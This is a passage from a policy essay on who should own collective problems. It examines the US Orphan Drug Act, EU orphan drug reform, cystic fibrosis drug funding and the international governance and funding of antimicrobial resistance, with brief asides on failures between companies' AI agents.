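| Outcome responsibility | Anyone whose choices led to the result, even without fault | The clinic, which chose to buy through an agent |
| Moral responsibility | Anyone who is to blame | Possibly nobody |
| Capacity | Anyone especially able to put it right | A marketplace or standards body that could define "delivery" |
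| Benefit | Anyone who gains from the situation | Companies that profit from purchases without human checks |
| Community | Anyone with a special tie to the victims | The health authority that serves the clinic's patients |

A theory that lists six grounds for responsibility without ranking them can't settle a dispute between a supplier that caused a loss and a standards body that could prevent the next one. It does narrow the list of candidates and show what each could reasonably say in its defence.

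Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under Miller's theory those who caused a harm, and are to blame for it, may not have to repair it. He adds that nothing forces states to do their part even when the theory identifies them as responsible. The first objection is somewhat weaker if one party can do the work and another can pay for it. Collins defends dividing the costs of a duty according to where the duty came from, so a capable body could act and then charge those who caused the harm or profited from it. Blomquist and colleagues have a similar worry about AI, and insist that shared responsibility for safety must not make the leading developers less accountable. The second objection is harder to answer, because showing who ought to act doesn't give anyone the power to make them do it.

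### How a problem gets attention

Governments take up some problems and neglect others that are just as serious. Jeremy Shiffman and Stephanie Smith proposed eleven factors, in four groups, to explain why this happens in global health (*Generation of political priority for global health initiatives*, 2007).

The first group of factors concerns the actors, including whether the people working on an issue agree with one another and whether they have respected leaders, effective institutions to guide them and support from campaigners. The second group concerns ideas, meaning how specialists describe the problem among themselves and how they present it to politicians. The third is political context, which includes moments when leaders are unusually open to a proposal and the rules and organisations already in place. The last group covers features of the issue itself, such as how severe it is,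 whether anyone can measure it convincingly, and whether affordable remedies exist.

Shiffman and Smith applied these factors to the campaign against deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, which began at a conference in Nairobi in 1987. About half a million women were dying each year, so severity alone should have made it a priority. They used documents and interviews to trace two decades of slow progress, and found difficulties in all four groups of factors. Specialists had disagreed for years about whether to train traditional birth attendants or focus on emergency care. Several United Nations agencies took part in the campaign, but none clearly led it. Maternal deaths were also hard to count in the countries where most of them occurred.

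The study shows how these obstacles can reinforce one another. For example, donors are less likely to pay for a remedy if the experts can't agree on one. But because nearly everything went badly in this case, the study can't show which factors mattered most, or whether fixing one or two would have been enough. Some of the factors may also be effects of political priority, since leaders and good statistics are easier to get once an issue has attracted money. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist for campaigners than as a way to predict which issues will succeed. Failures between different companies' agents do badly on the checklist's measurement item, because nobody yet knows how common they are.

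### One lead body or many?

If a problem does get attention, governments can give it to one body or leave it to several. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known case for using several bodies. She called an arrangement polycentric if it had many centres of authority of different sizes that made their own decisions but took account of one another.

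Some of her early evidence came from the 1970s, when she and her colleagues compared similar American neighbourhoods and found that small and medium-sized police departments served them at least as well as large ones. She later studied irrigation systems, forests and fisheries, and found many where the users had written their own rules and punished those who broke them. These users knew the resource well, could see who was cheating and had to go on living beside one another. Having many centres also lets people try different rules and copy the ones that work, and a mistake by one centre doesn't affect everybody.

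Ostrom extended the argument to climate change, urging cities, regions and companies to act without waiting for a global treaty. She acknowledged the drawbacks, including free riding and the chance that polluters would move to places with weaker rules. Her findings apply more readily to a marketplace whose members trade every week than to agents on the open web, which often meet only once, may not know whom they are dealing with and can easily go elsewhere.

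Olson also favoured governments of different sizes, but for a different reason. A government too small for a problem will ignore the benefits its work brings to people outside its borders. One too large may neglect a project that helps only a minority, because most voters would pay for it and get nothing back. He therefore wanted each government's boundaries to match the people its work affects.

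The main argument for a lead body is that specialised centres can miss problems that none of them covers. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives the example of smallpox eradication, which may have depended on a break in Sudan's civil war. The WHO led the campaign but had neither the authority nor the means to intervene in a war. Overlapping centres can also recreate the problem of many hands if each assumes another is dealing with the matter.

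But appointing a leader doesn't guarantee good results. Alexander Shakow, a former World Bank official, reviewed lead institutions for the Task Force and rated the International Monetary Fund (IMF) "quite effective" and the WHO only moderately so. Most of the institutions had strong mandates, but all had at least one serious weakness. For instance, the IMF's unequal voting rules led people to question whether its decisions were legitimate.

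The choice can also differ between parts of a problem. In the cities Ostrom studied, many separate departments patrolled the streets, while a few specialised agencies ran crime laboratories that served them all. A register of failures between companies' agents would be more like a laboratory than a patrol, because it could reveal a pattern only if many companies reported to it.

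## How did rare diseases get an owner and a market?

In the United States, a small office at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, leads the work on drugs for rare diseases. It decides which drugs qualify for special help, and many companies independently choose which ones to develop. This arrangement began in the early 1980s, after patients with uncommon diseases found that nobody in government or industry was responsible for getting them a drug.

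### A fixed cost and few patients

Developing a drug costs roughly the same whether it will treat a thousand people or a million. A drug for a rare disease may cost even more to develop, because trial volunteers are harder to find (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*, 2019).

Suppose a drug costs $600 million to develop, and its maker earns $20,000 from each patient over the years it sells the drug, after manufacturing costs. The company needs 30,000 patients to break even. A disease with 15,000 patients would bring in $300 million, half the development cost, so a company that expects this won't develop the drug. It could break even by doubling what it earns from each patient, but only if insurers would accept the price.

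No company would benefit from a rival's drug for a rare disease, and each correctly expects to lose money developing its own. This differs from the case of the ten companies and the monitoring service, where each company waited for the others to pay.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress raised the fixed cost of bringing a drug to market by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. The historian Mikami (2017) writes in *Orphans in the Market* that some companies had previously supplied medicines at a loss as a public service. When the FDA asked companies to file a notice for every drug they already had in trials, they withdrew a quarter of the drugs. At a conference in 1963, the paediatrician Harry Shirkey used the term "pharmaceutical orphans" for drugs that companies had got approved for adults but not for children. The word "orphan"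 later spread to drugs for rare diseases.

An FDA committee considered these drugs in 1975 and decided that the reasons for their neglect were too varied for it to recommend anything.

### Patients, hearings and a television drama

Around 1980, Abbey Meyers's young son lost access to pimozide, an experimental drug that had begun to help his Tourette syndrome. The manufacturer had been developing pimozide mainly for schizophrenia, a much more common illness, and stopped when the drug failed to treat it, as Grant recounts in *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*. Sharon Dobkin, who had a rare condition that causes sudden muscle jerks, depended on a substance that her doctor, Melvin Van Woert, had to make in his own laboratory. He had asked the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the drug industry's association for help, but none of them had a solution.

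Dobkin and Van Woert persuaded their member of Congress, Elizabeth Holtzman, to introduce a bill in 1980 that offered companies financial help to bring such drugs to market. KEI, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, notes that the bill would also have let the government ask for its money back if a drug proved especially profitable. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, held a hearing that June, but no one from the industry came to testify.

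Before testifying, Meyers had contacted other patient groups, and some had told her that nobody had ever tried to develop a drug for their members. Her testimony widened the issue from rescuing abandoned drugs to creating new ones, which also gave the campaign a larger constituency. Some rare diseases affected only about a dozen patients, but in the early 1980s the roughly 5,000 rare diseases together affected 20 to 25 million Americans, according to the FDA's historian, Swann, in *The Story Behind the Orphan Drug Act*.

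Holtzman's bill failed, but Maurice Klugman, a television producer with a rare cancer, read a small *Los Angeles Times* article about the hearing. His brother Jack starred in *Quincy, M.E.*, a popular drama about a medical examiner, and in March 1981 the show broadcast an episode about a teenager with Tourette syndrome. Jack Klugman then testified before Waxman's subcommittee, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

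The large drug companies began attending the hearings, but they opposed a special law. They argued that the FDA was too slow with all drugs and that orphan drugs were just the worst example. Mikami credits a new coalition of patients and researchers, along with the makers of generic drugs, with saving the bill Waxman had introduced in December 1981. The generic makers realised that companies often abandoned drugs because nobody could patent them, and that unpatented drugs were their own line of business. They set up an institute to encourage generic firms to take on orphan drugs. The large companies were competing with the generic firms for favours from Congress and didn't want to look worse, so they dropped their opposition. President Reagan signed the Orphan Drug Act in January 1983.

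The patients' cause was much the same in 1983 as in 1975, but by then they had a common organisation, a simple description of the problem, a remedy that cost the government little at first, and an opponent with something to lose by holding out.

### What the Act offers

Companies can claim the Act's benefits only for a drug that the FDA has designated as an orphan. At first they had to show that the drug would lose money. The FDA found this impossible to judge, because applications did not normally include a drug's price or development costs. Marion Finkel, who ran the FDA's new orphan products office, proposed a limit of 100,000 patients instead. Meyers, the only other woman at a meeting on the subject, took her to the ladies' room during a break and asked for 200,000, because the lower figure would have excluded Tourette syndrome, multiple sclerosis and narcolepsy. Congress set the limit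 at 200,000 in 1984. A drug for a more common disease can still qualify if its developer shows that sales would not recover the cost.

The patient limit is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of profitability because it ignores price. A low-priced drug for 300,000 people may need a lot of help even if a high-priced drug for 150,000 needs none. Bagley and colleagues add that the US population has grown by more than 90 million since 1984 while the limit has not changed, so a disease that affects the same share of people as it did then may no longer qualify.

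The best-known benefit is seven years of market exclusivity, during which the FDA may not approve a competitor's version of the same drug for the same use. Exclusivity doesn't stop a rival from selling a different drug for the same disease. Congress first offered it only for drugs without patents and extended it to patentable ones in 1985. Exclusivity adds little for a drug with a strong, long patent. According to figures that Bagley and colleagues cite, exclusivity outlasted the patents for half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but for only 18% of those approved from 2005 to 2014.

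The second large benefit is a tax credit for the cost of clinical trials (tests in patients). Waxman's bill proposed a 90% credit, the Act set it at 50%, and Congress cut it to 25% in 2017. Companies claimed an estimated $2.3 billion that year. In a master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Drug Pipeline*, Yang (2022) linked the cut to fewer orphan drugs in development.

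The credit is push funding, money that supports research whatever the outcome. Exclusivity is a pull incentive, a reward the company gets only if it delivers an approved drug. Some drugs need both. Suppose that, for the disease with 15,000 patients, $400 million of the $600 million goes on clinical trials, and seven years of exclusivity raise the company's earnings from $20,000 to $30,000 a patient.

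| Help available | Cost to the company | Earnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | $300 million | Loses $300 million |
| 50% tax credit | $400 million | $300 million | Loses $100 million |
| Exclusivity | $600 million | $450 million | Loses $150 million |
| Exclusivity and 50% credit | $400 million | $450 million | Gains $50 million |
| Exclusivity and 25% credit | $500 million | $450 million | Loses $50 million |

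With only 1,000 patients, the company would earn at most $30 million, and neither version of the credit would come close to covering the shortfall.

The Act also authorised grants for clinical trials, but the Reagan administration provided no budget for them in 1983 or 1984. These grants can go to a university researcher who owes no tax and has nothing to sell. The last benefit is a waiver of the FDA's fee for reviewing a new drug. Grant put its value at $1 million per application in 2008.

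### The office and the patients' organisation

The FDA's Office of Orphan Products Development already existed when the Act passed. It decides which drugs to designate, awards the grants and advises companies on designing trials with few patients. In 2017 the FDA designated 476 potential products, a record at the time.

The office does fairly well on the four tests of ownership. It has a mandate and a permanent place in a government agency, and Congress can question the FDA about the results. Its power is more limited, because it can make a drug more attractive to develop but can't order a company to try if none applies. The office therefore owns the task of running the incentives, but a disease that attracts no applicant still has no owner in practice.

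Patients took on some of the remaining work. Meyers's coalition, which had formed to watch over Waxman's bill, became the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD). It publishes information on diseases that many doctors never see, and in 1987 it began helping patients pay for medicines, according to NORD's *The Orphan Drug Act* (2023). NORD has no authority over anyone, but it has outlasted the politicians who wrote the Act. It has lobbied for the law's incentives and has sometimes criticised companies that profit from the law.

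Congress also created a temporary National Commission on Orphan Diseases in 1985 to examine what public agencies and private organisations were doing. Meyers and Van Woert were members. In 1989 the commission reported that the government had spent $1.3 billion on rare-disease research in 1987, more than half of it on about 200 rare cancers. About $640 million went to the other 4,800 or so diseases. No office inside the FDA could have corrected that imbalance, because most of the money belonged to other agencies.

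### Europe's rules

Britain had once tried a more direct approach. In the 1970s J. M. Walshe, a Cambridge doctor, made a drug for Wilson's disease, a rare inherited disorder, in his laboratory because no manufacturer would. After he complained in a medical journal, the health department obtained permission for trials in 1978, helped a chemical company develop a production method, and had the company supply the drug. The government had in effect taken responsibility for one drug. This was quick and needed no monopoly, but it relied on Walshe having already discovered the treatment, so it offered little to patients whose diseases had no known treatment.

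By the mid-1990s European governments were moving towards the American model. Mikami attributes this partly to their wish for a biotechnology industry like that of the United States. The European Union's regulation of 2000 covers diseases that affect fewer than 5 people in 10,000, slightly below the American limit of about 6 in 10,000. It gives ten years of market exclusivity, compared with seven in the United States. Support for research varies by country.

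The EU has now revised these terms. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. The new rules enter into force on 23 December, but most will not apply until December 2028. The reform also creates a voucher to reward new antibiotics.

Several law firms described the orphan provisions while the text was still a draft. CMS's *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation* explains that, under that draft, most orphan drugs would get nine years of exclusivity and "breakthrough" drugs eleven. A breakthrough drug has to treat a condition with no authorised treatment and reduce illness or death to a degree that matters to patients. Taylor Wessing's *The 2026 pharma package* adds that a company could gain one more year each time it got the drug approved for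 another rare disease, up to twice.

For a standard drug, the effective cut is more than one year. Under the old rules, a rival could not apply until the ten years ended, and approval then took about another year, so protection really lasted about eleven years. The draft let rivals apply during the final two years and start selling as soon as exclusivity ended. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a standard orphan drug would therefore lose about two years of protection, while a breakthrough drug would keep about what it has today. The draft thus directs the reward towards diseases with no treatment, which the American rules don't do.

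Another year or two of exclusivity may not bring many more drugs to European patients. In *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency*, Martin and colleagues followed 814 orphan approvals that the FDA granted from 2011 to 2023. European regulators authorised 29% of them as orphan drugs and another 38% as ordinary drugs. The remaining 33% had no European authorisation, and the researchers suspect that companies often didn't expect to earn enough in Europe to launch there. If so, what European health systems are willing to pay matters more than the extra exclusivity.

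### Did the Act work?

In the decade before the Act, the FDA approved 10 drugs for rare diseases. From 2006 to 2015 it approved 274. NORD counts more than 880 by 2023 and credits them all to the Act. That can't be right, because biology advanced enormously over those forty years, insurers began paying far higher prices, and some companies were already developing their drugs before they could claim any benefit under the Act.

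The economist Wesley Yin tried to isolate the Act's effect in a study published in 2008. An earlier version, Yin (2006), *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, gives the details. Yin started from NORD's list of 1,177 uncommon diseases, which dated from soon after the Act, before companies had much chance to invent new categories. Of these, 1,023 stayed below 200,000 American patients throughout the study period. Another 148 stayed above that limit, so drugs for them did not qualify by patient numbers. He counted the clinical trials that began for each disease every year from 1981 to 1994.

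The diseases above the limit show what would probably have happened without the Act, since they went through the same changes in science and investment. Yin found that the Act raised the yearly number of new trials for rare diseases by 68%, beyond any increase for the comparison group. Of the rare diseases, 61 had a new trial in the three years before the Act took full effect, and 111 had one in the three years after.

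Yin acknowledges two weaknesses in the comparison. Three years is a short time to establish the earlier trend, and the 68% would overstate the gain if companies moved money from diseases just above the limit to diseases below it.

New trials for rare diseases nearly tripled in the first three years, and the effect then fell by more than half. Yin attributes this to companies starting with drugs they had already discovered and abandoned, like Meyers's pimozide. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, trials doubled at first and the effect then largely faded. For those with 100,000 to 200,000, the initial effect was bigger and most of it lasted. The 2006 figures were too imprecise to rule out that the two groups had responded alike. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic of the 1,000-patient disease, and Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, also concludes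 that a tax credit achieves least where revenue is smallest, because it lowers costs but adds nothing to revenue.

The Act's main failure is that the great majority of rare diseases have no approved treatment. BIO's *Impact of the Orphan Drug Tax Credit on Treatments for Rare Diseases* puts the share with one at only 4%, but the page is undated and BIO is the biotechnology industry's lobby group, which wants larger incentives. The share of patients without a treatment is probably lower than the share of diseases without one, because companies are most likely to have worked on the least rare of these diseases.

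### Paying for drugs that needed no help

The opposite complaint is that the Act rewards companies for drugs they would have developed anyway. A company can collect the reward by dividing a common disease into parts small enough to qualify. A disease with 250,000 patients is over the limit, but its "severe form" might have 150,000. Once the drug is on the market, doctors can legally prescribe it for the other 100,000.

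Yin looked for this too. Companies may define a narrower category without gaming the rules, because a drug may work only for some patients. But companies doing only that would subdivide rare diseases as readily as common ones, and Yin found that they seldom subdivided rare diseases. They ran far more trials for subdivisions of diseases with slightly more than 200,000 patients, where subdividing allowed the drug to qualify. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs much more often than the size of the approved group would suggest. Yin estimated that a quarter of the trials the Act generated came from this kind of splitting. For at least 10%, companies had relabelled trials they would have run anyway.

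By 1990 some orphan drugs were already highly profitable. A House hearing that February examined three of them. Genentech and Eli Lilly had begun work on human growth hormone in the late 1970s, well before the Act passed, and Meyers testified that giving them its benefits was plain abuse. Amgen had obtained orphan status for erythropoietin, a treatment for anaemia, by naming one rare use although it knew of others. A competitor called this "salami slicing". The third drug, for a type of pneumonia common in people with AIDS, had qualified when doctors had identified few AIDS patients, and it kept its monopoly as the epidemic grew.

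Genentech replied that its hormone replaced a more expensive product and that uninsured patients could get it free. Some members of the subcommittee saw nothing wrong with a company profiting from incentives that Congress had offered. The subcommittee also considered ending a drug's orphan status once its sales passed a ceiling, but this would have weakened the prospect of profit that the law relied on. Later that year Congress passed a milder amendment. It would have withdrawn orphan status from drugs whose patient population grew past 200,000 and let companies that had developed the same drug at the same time share the exclusivity. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it. Holtzman's repayment clause would have dealt with all three drugs more simply, since the companies could have kept their incentives until the drugs made money.

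Only a minority of orphan drugs become very large commercial successes. *The US Orphan Drug Act*, a review of the first 352 approvals, found that at least 9% had become blockbusters, with annual sales above $1 billion. The review called for reforms that would keep the seven years of exclusivity.

High prices affect more people. In a large database of insurance claims, Bagley and colleagues found that orphan drugs accounted for 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs from 1995 to 2005 and 20.6% from 2006 to 2016. Exclusivity only partly explains the high prices. Many orphan drug markets are too small to attract a second manufacturer even after every legal protection has expired, so the first company keeps its monopoly.

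Higher prices also undermine the original case for the Act. If insurers now pay $60,000 for the drug in the example instead of $20,000, it breaks even with 10,000 patients instead of 30,000, and a company with 15,000 patients to serve needs no tax credit. Bagley and colleagues therefore doubt that the Act still leads to many drugs that would not otherwise exist.

Defenders can answer that half of all orphan drugs approved in the United States were the first of their kind, a much higher rate than for other drugs. Testing an old drug for a new rare use also takes trials that a company might not run without a reward. These are fair reasons to help some orphan drugs, but the Act helps every drug that meets the patient limit. A better-aimed law would require regulators to estimate profitability, which the FDA found it couldn't do in 1983. The EU's breakthrough category avoids this difficulty because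 it depends on whether patients already have a treatment, which regulators can check.

### Recent changes in the United States

Congress has mostly moved in the other direction. A 2022 law lets Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate prices for some of its costliest drugs. It exempted orphan drugs only if they were designated for a single rare disease. A company that tested its drug against a second one could lose the exemption, which discouraged such tests. In July 2025, a budget law extended the exemption to drugs for any number of rare diseases, provided that all their approved uses are for rare diseases. The change applies to prices that take effect from 2028.

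This removes the penalty for further research, but it also shields the drugs that need protection least, those that earn very large sums from several rare cancers. The exemption could soon be worth more, because Medicare's negotiations may expand in the next Congress (Bilodeau, 2026, *5 pharma policy fights to watch in the next Congress*).

In February 2026 Congress settled a dispute over what exclusivity covers. The FDA had approved one company's drug for adults with a rare muscle disorder and then another company's version of the same drug for patients aged 6 to 17. The first company sued, and in 2021 an appeals court ruled that its exclusivity covered the whole disease, including in children. The new law limits exclusivity to the approved use, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Better Late Than Never?* (2026). A company can no longer keep rivals from selling the same drug for patients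 its own approval does not cover. But several companies may now hold exclusivity for the same drug in different groups of patients, which rewards them for dividing a disease into narrow categories.

The same law revived a separate incentive for rare childhood diseases, the priority review voucher. When the FDA approves a drug for such a disease, it can give the company a voucher that cuts the review of another drug from ten months to six. The company can use the voucher or sell it. A large company with a promising diabetes drug, for example, might pay a lot to start selling it four months sooner. Vouchers have recently sold for $150 million to $200 million, and one sold for $205 million in March 2026, according to *A rare opportunity* (2026), an article by the head of a rare-disease company.

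A voucher worth $200 million would help the 1,000-patient drug far more than exclusivity would, because the voucher's value doesn't depend on how many patients the drug treats. The government pays almost nothing directly because the voucher's buyer pays the developer, but FDA reviewers have to speed up their review of the buyer's drug, which may not be medically urgent.

Congress created the programme in 2012, and by December 2025 the FDA had awarded 63 vouchers for drugs covering 47 diseases, by NORD's count (2025). The count doesn't show how many of those drugs depended on the voucher. Akin's *Congress rallies to extend rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program* notes that Congress has asked its audit office to study the question. The FDA can award vouchers until 30 September 2029. In April 2026 it asked Congress to make the programme permanent, since a drug takes many years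 to develop and a company can't rely on a reward that may lapse before the drug is ready.

### A charity that paid for its own drug

Cystic fibrosis, an inherited condition that clogs the lungs with thick mucus, was on the list of diseases Meyers read to Congress in 1980. At the end of the 1990s, it affected about 30,000 Americans. The Act's incentives had been available for more than fifteen years, but no company had a drug that corrected the underlying defect.

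In 2000 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a charity that parents had started in 1955, agreed to pay Aurora Biosciences, a small Californian company, up to about $47 million to search for compounds that would repair the faulty protein. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora the next year and continued the work. The foundation eventually put in about $150 million in return for a right to royalties. It also had a registry of patients and a network of clinics ready to run trials, which spared Vertex much of the work of finding volunteers with a rare disease.

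The FDA approved the first drug, Kalydeco, in 2012. It worked only for the roughly 4% of patients with a particular mutation, but Bagley and colleagues describe the relief it brings them as life-changing. Trikafta, a combination approved in 2019, suits about 90% of patients.

The foundation chose a disease, looked for someone to work on it and kept paying for more than a decade, which the FDA's office could not do. It had a mandate from its donors, a lasting budget and, through its contracts, some power over the research. But its accountability was weak, as became clear when the drug was priced. Vertex charged about $300,000 a year for Kalydeco, and the foundation stood to gain from every sale even though it represented the patients. In 2014 it sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion, which it could spend on further research. Insurers and taxpayers had supplied much of that money through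 the price of the drug, but they had no seat on the foundation's board.

Few other patient groups could repeat this. The foundation had been raising money for decades, and scientists had identified the faulty gene in 1989, so Aurora knew what it was trying to fix. The orphan incentives also offered a reward at the end, which Vertex received. A family whose child is one of fifty with a disease has no such organisation to turn to, and is in much the same position as Van Woert was when he went from agency to agency asking for help.

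## Who leads on antimicrobial resistance, and who pays?

Antimicrobial resistance occurs when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Four international agencies jointly lead the international response, but they can only advise governments. National governments, charities and drug companies fund new antibiotics, and each decides for itself how much to pay.

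According to ReAct's *From dialogue to progress* (2026), a briefing from an international campaign network, antibiotic resistance causes more than 1.1 million deaths a year. The UK government's *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025), a progress report, gives 4.95 million for 2019. The higher figure includes people who had a resistant infection but might have died even if the drugs had worked.

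### Too much use and too little revenue

Existing antibiotics are a common resource. Each course of treatment kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones with more room to multiply and spread. The patient gets the whole benefit of the cure, but the drug then works slightly less well for everyone who needs it later. A doctor who considers only the current patient will therefore prescribe too often.

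Companies develop too few new antibiotics. Doctors should save a new one for infections that older drugs can't cure, so that bacteria have little chance to adapt to it. But a company that charges by the dose then sells very few doses.

Suppose hospitals give a new antibiotic to 5,000 patients a year at $5,000 each, which brings in $25 million a year. If the drug cost $600 million to develop, like the imaginary orphan drug in the previous section, the company would need 24 years to recover its money, even if manufacturing were free. Its patent would expire before then. If doctors prescribed more carefully and halved their use, the company would need 48 years. It could recover its money faster by persuading doctors to prescribe the drug to people who don't need it, but bacteria would then become resistant to it sooner.

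Now suppose health services together agree to pay the company $100 million a year to keep the drug available. The company recovers the $600 million in six years, whether doctors treat 5,000 patients or 50, and has no reason to push for more sales. This is delinkage, which means paying a supplier for making a product available rather than for the quantity sold. Many cities pay firefighters in a similar way, so that their income doesn't depend on how many fires they put out.

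Market exclusivity, the best-known reward for rare-disease drugs, does little for an antibiotic like this one. It keeps competitors from copying the drug, but the company still sells little because doctors rightly use it sparingly. The company also can't easily charge as much as makers of rare-disease drugs do, because patients take an antibiotic for days or weeks, while many people with rare diseases take their medicines for life, and because cheap older antibiotics still cure most infections.

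In June 2018 the FDA approved plazomicin, an antibiotic from the small Californian company Achaogen, for serious urinary tract infections. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Plazomicin didn't earn enough to cover the manufacturing, further safety studies and sales force that a drug needs after approval.

Like Achaogen, several small companies have gone bankrupt after winning approval for an antibiotic, and many large ones have left the field, according to *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Research subsidies would not have been enough to save the small companies, because they failed after the research was done.

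### Who leads?

In 2015, WHO member states adopted a Global Action Plan on antimicrobial resistance, under which countries write their own national plans. In May 2026, they adopted an updated plan for 2026 to 2036, as described in Down To Earth's *79th World Health Assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance*.

Four agencies, known as the Quadripartite, share responsibility for the plan because resistant bacteria move between people, livestock, food and water. The WHO covers human health, the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) covers animals, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization covers farming and food, and the UN Environment Programme covers the environment. Other bodies have formed around the group.

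| Body | Task | Main weakness as an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Quadripartite | Coordinates the global plan and issues guidance | Can't require governments to follow it |
| Global Leaders Group | Advises, campaigns and reviews progress | Members speak only for themselves |
| Multi-Partner Trust Fund | Helps countries carry out their plans | Depends on donations |
| Ministerial conferences | Bring governments together to make commitments and review progress | Meet about every two years, and the commitments are voluntary |
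| Independent evidence panel | Would assess the evidence for governments | Missed its 2025 start date |

The Quadripartite, a group of four agencies, is the lead institution. In 2022, a ministerial conference in Oman set targets for antibiotic use and asked the group for guidance on meeting them. In 2024, the UN General Assembly asked it to create an evidence panel. But the Quadripartite clearly passes only the first of the four tests of ownership.

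Four agencies share the mandate on antimicrobial resistance, but each also has its own priorities. In April 2026, for example, WOAH published a report that contained the draft global plan and also set out four areas for investment (WOAH, 2026).

Its money for this problem is much less secure. The trust fund, set up in 2019 to help countries get started, has a target of $100 million. GHTC, a coalition that promotes research on medicines and vaccines for global health, welcomed the figure as a concrete commitment when governments endorsed it in 2024. Spread across the UN's 193 members, $100 million comes to about half a million dollars each. The United Kingdom spent more than £560 million on its own programme in four years, according to *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending. The fund is meant to attract other spending,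 so it doesn't have to cover every country's costs. But many national plans in poorer countries are badly underfunded, and ReAct expects cuts in foreign aid to widen the gap.

The Quadripartite also lacks power over the governments whose actions matter most. The global plan is soft law, meaning it isn't legally binding. Forty-seven countries backed the targets set in Oman, which were the first global targets with deadlines for antibiotic use in people and animals. But a country that misses them faces no penalty.

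Accountability is also weak, because countries report their progress in a self-assessment survey. In *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2026), a report on the years 2022 to 2024, the Quadripartite organizations admit that the pace and coherence of the response fall short of what is needed, but nobody in particular has to answer for the shortfall.

ReAct blames a fragmented system in which mandates are often unclear and nobody has settled how the bodies relate to one another. Some evidence supports this. For example, the Global Leaders Group and the ministerial conferences both review progress, so a government that disliked one review could wait for the other. But clearer mandates wouldn't give any of these bodies more money or authority, and a government could still ignore its targets.

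ReAct partly accepts this, since it also asks governments to consider whether soft law is enough. Some had already called for a binding treaty in 2019. A treaty would need something to make countries comply, such as the trade restrictions and payments that made the Montreal Protocol effective. ReAct takes a more modest option from climate policy, a fixed cycle in which countries report against agreed commitments, outsiders check the reports and ministers discuss the results. This would improve accountability without a treaty, but it wouldn't provide any funding.

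### The panel and the Abuja conference

An advisory group to the UN Secretary-General proposed an independent evidence panel in 2019. Data on resistance are scattered among hospitals, farms and environmental agencies, so a government with limited money struggles to judge whether to spend it on, say, cleaner water or better diagnostic tests. The panel would assess the evidence and show which measures work where, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. In September 2024 the General Assembly invited the four Quadripartite agencies to establish the panel in 2025.

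*Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (Munoz Tellez, 2025) reported on 5 December 2025 that the Quadripartite organisations planned to launch the panel on 10 December. But in March 2026 they were still summarising governments' comments on its founding document, in the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Summary report of the IPEA UN Member States consultation* (2026). The Global Leaders Group on AMR's *Summary note for the Information session* (2026) described the process as continuing in April, and ReAct still called the panel "forthcoming" in May, when it was at least five months late.

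One difficulty was legal. *Why the IPEA Matters Now*, a brief from GARDP, a non-profit that develops antibiotics, points out that the General Assembly had invited the agencies to set up the panel without settling who had the authority to do so. The four agencies, each with its own set of member governments, had to find a valid way to create a single body.

The other difficulty was how much control governments should have. Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID (2025), a policy research centre and a European society of infection specialists, explain that the November 2025 draft gave the decisions to a committee of 30 independent experts and reduced governments' direct involvement. The Center for Global Development's *Proposals for improving the Draft 1 of the Founding document*, signed by organisations and individuals, welcomed the change but still called the proposed structure inadequate. Experts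 who don't answer to governments can be blunter about what is failing, but governments may find it easier to ignore a panel in which they had little part.

The fifth ministerial conference was due to take up these questions in Abuja, Nigeria, from 28 to 30 June 2026, but it was postponed. ReAct's *Abuja meeting postponed* (2026), published two days before the planned opening, noted that the reasons for the delay were not fully clear. The Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *5th Global High-Level Ministerial Conference on Antimicrobial Resistance (AMR)* gives the new dates as 6 to 8 December. As of 5 December 2026, the conference had not yet taken place.

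A five-month delay matters more here than it would for an agency with permanent staff and its own powers. The previous conference, in Jeddah in 2024, made these meetings the main occasion for governments to answer for their commitments.

### Paying for research in advance

While the international bodies negotiate, other organisations fund the search for new drugs. Most of this money is push funding, like the orphan drug tax credit. Different funders cover different stages of the search.

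CARB-X, based at Boston University, supports companies in the early stages of drug development, as they look for promising compounds and prepare to test them in people. It also funds vaccines and diagnostic tests. In 2026 it planned two calls for proposals that would include chemical structures unlike those of existing drugs, since bacteria are less likely to be resistant to them already. Governments and charities fund CARB-X. One of the charities, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, renewed its support in November 2026 with $60 million over four years (CARB-X, 2026).

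GARDP, the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, is a non-profit that the WHO helped found in 2016. It works mainly on late-stage trials and on getting the resulting drugs to poorer countries. It sponsored the main trial of zoliflodacin, a new treatment for gonorrhoea that the FDA approved in December 2025. As a non-profit, GARDP can work on a drug that poor countries need even if nobody expects to earn much from it.

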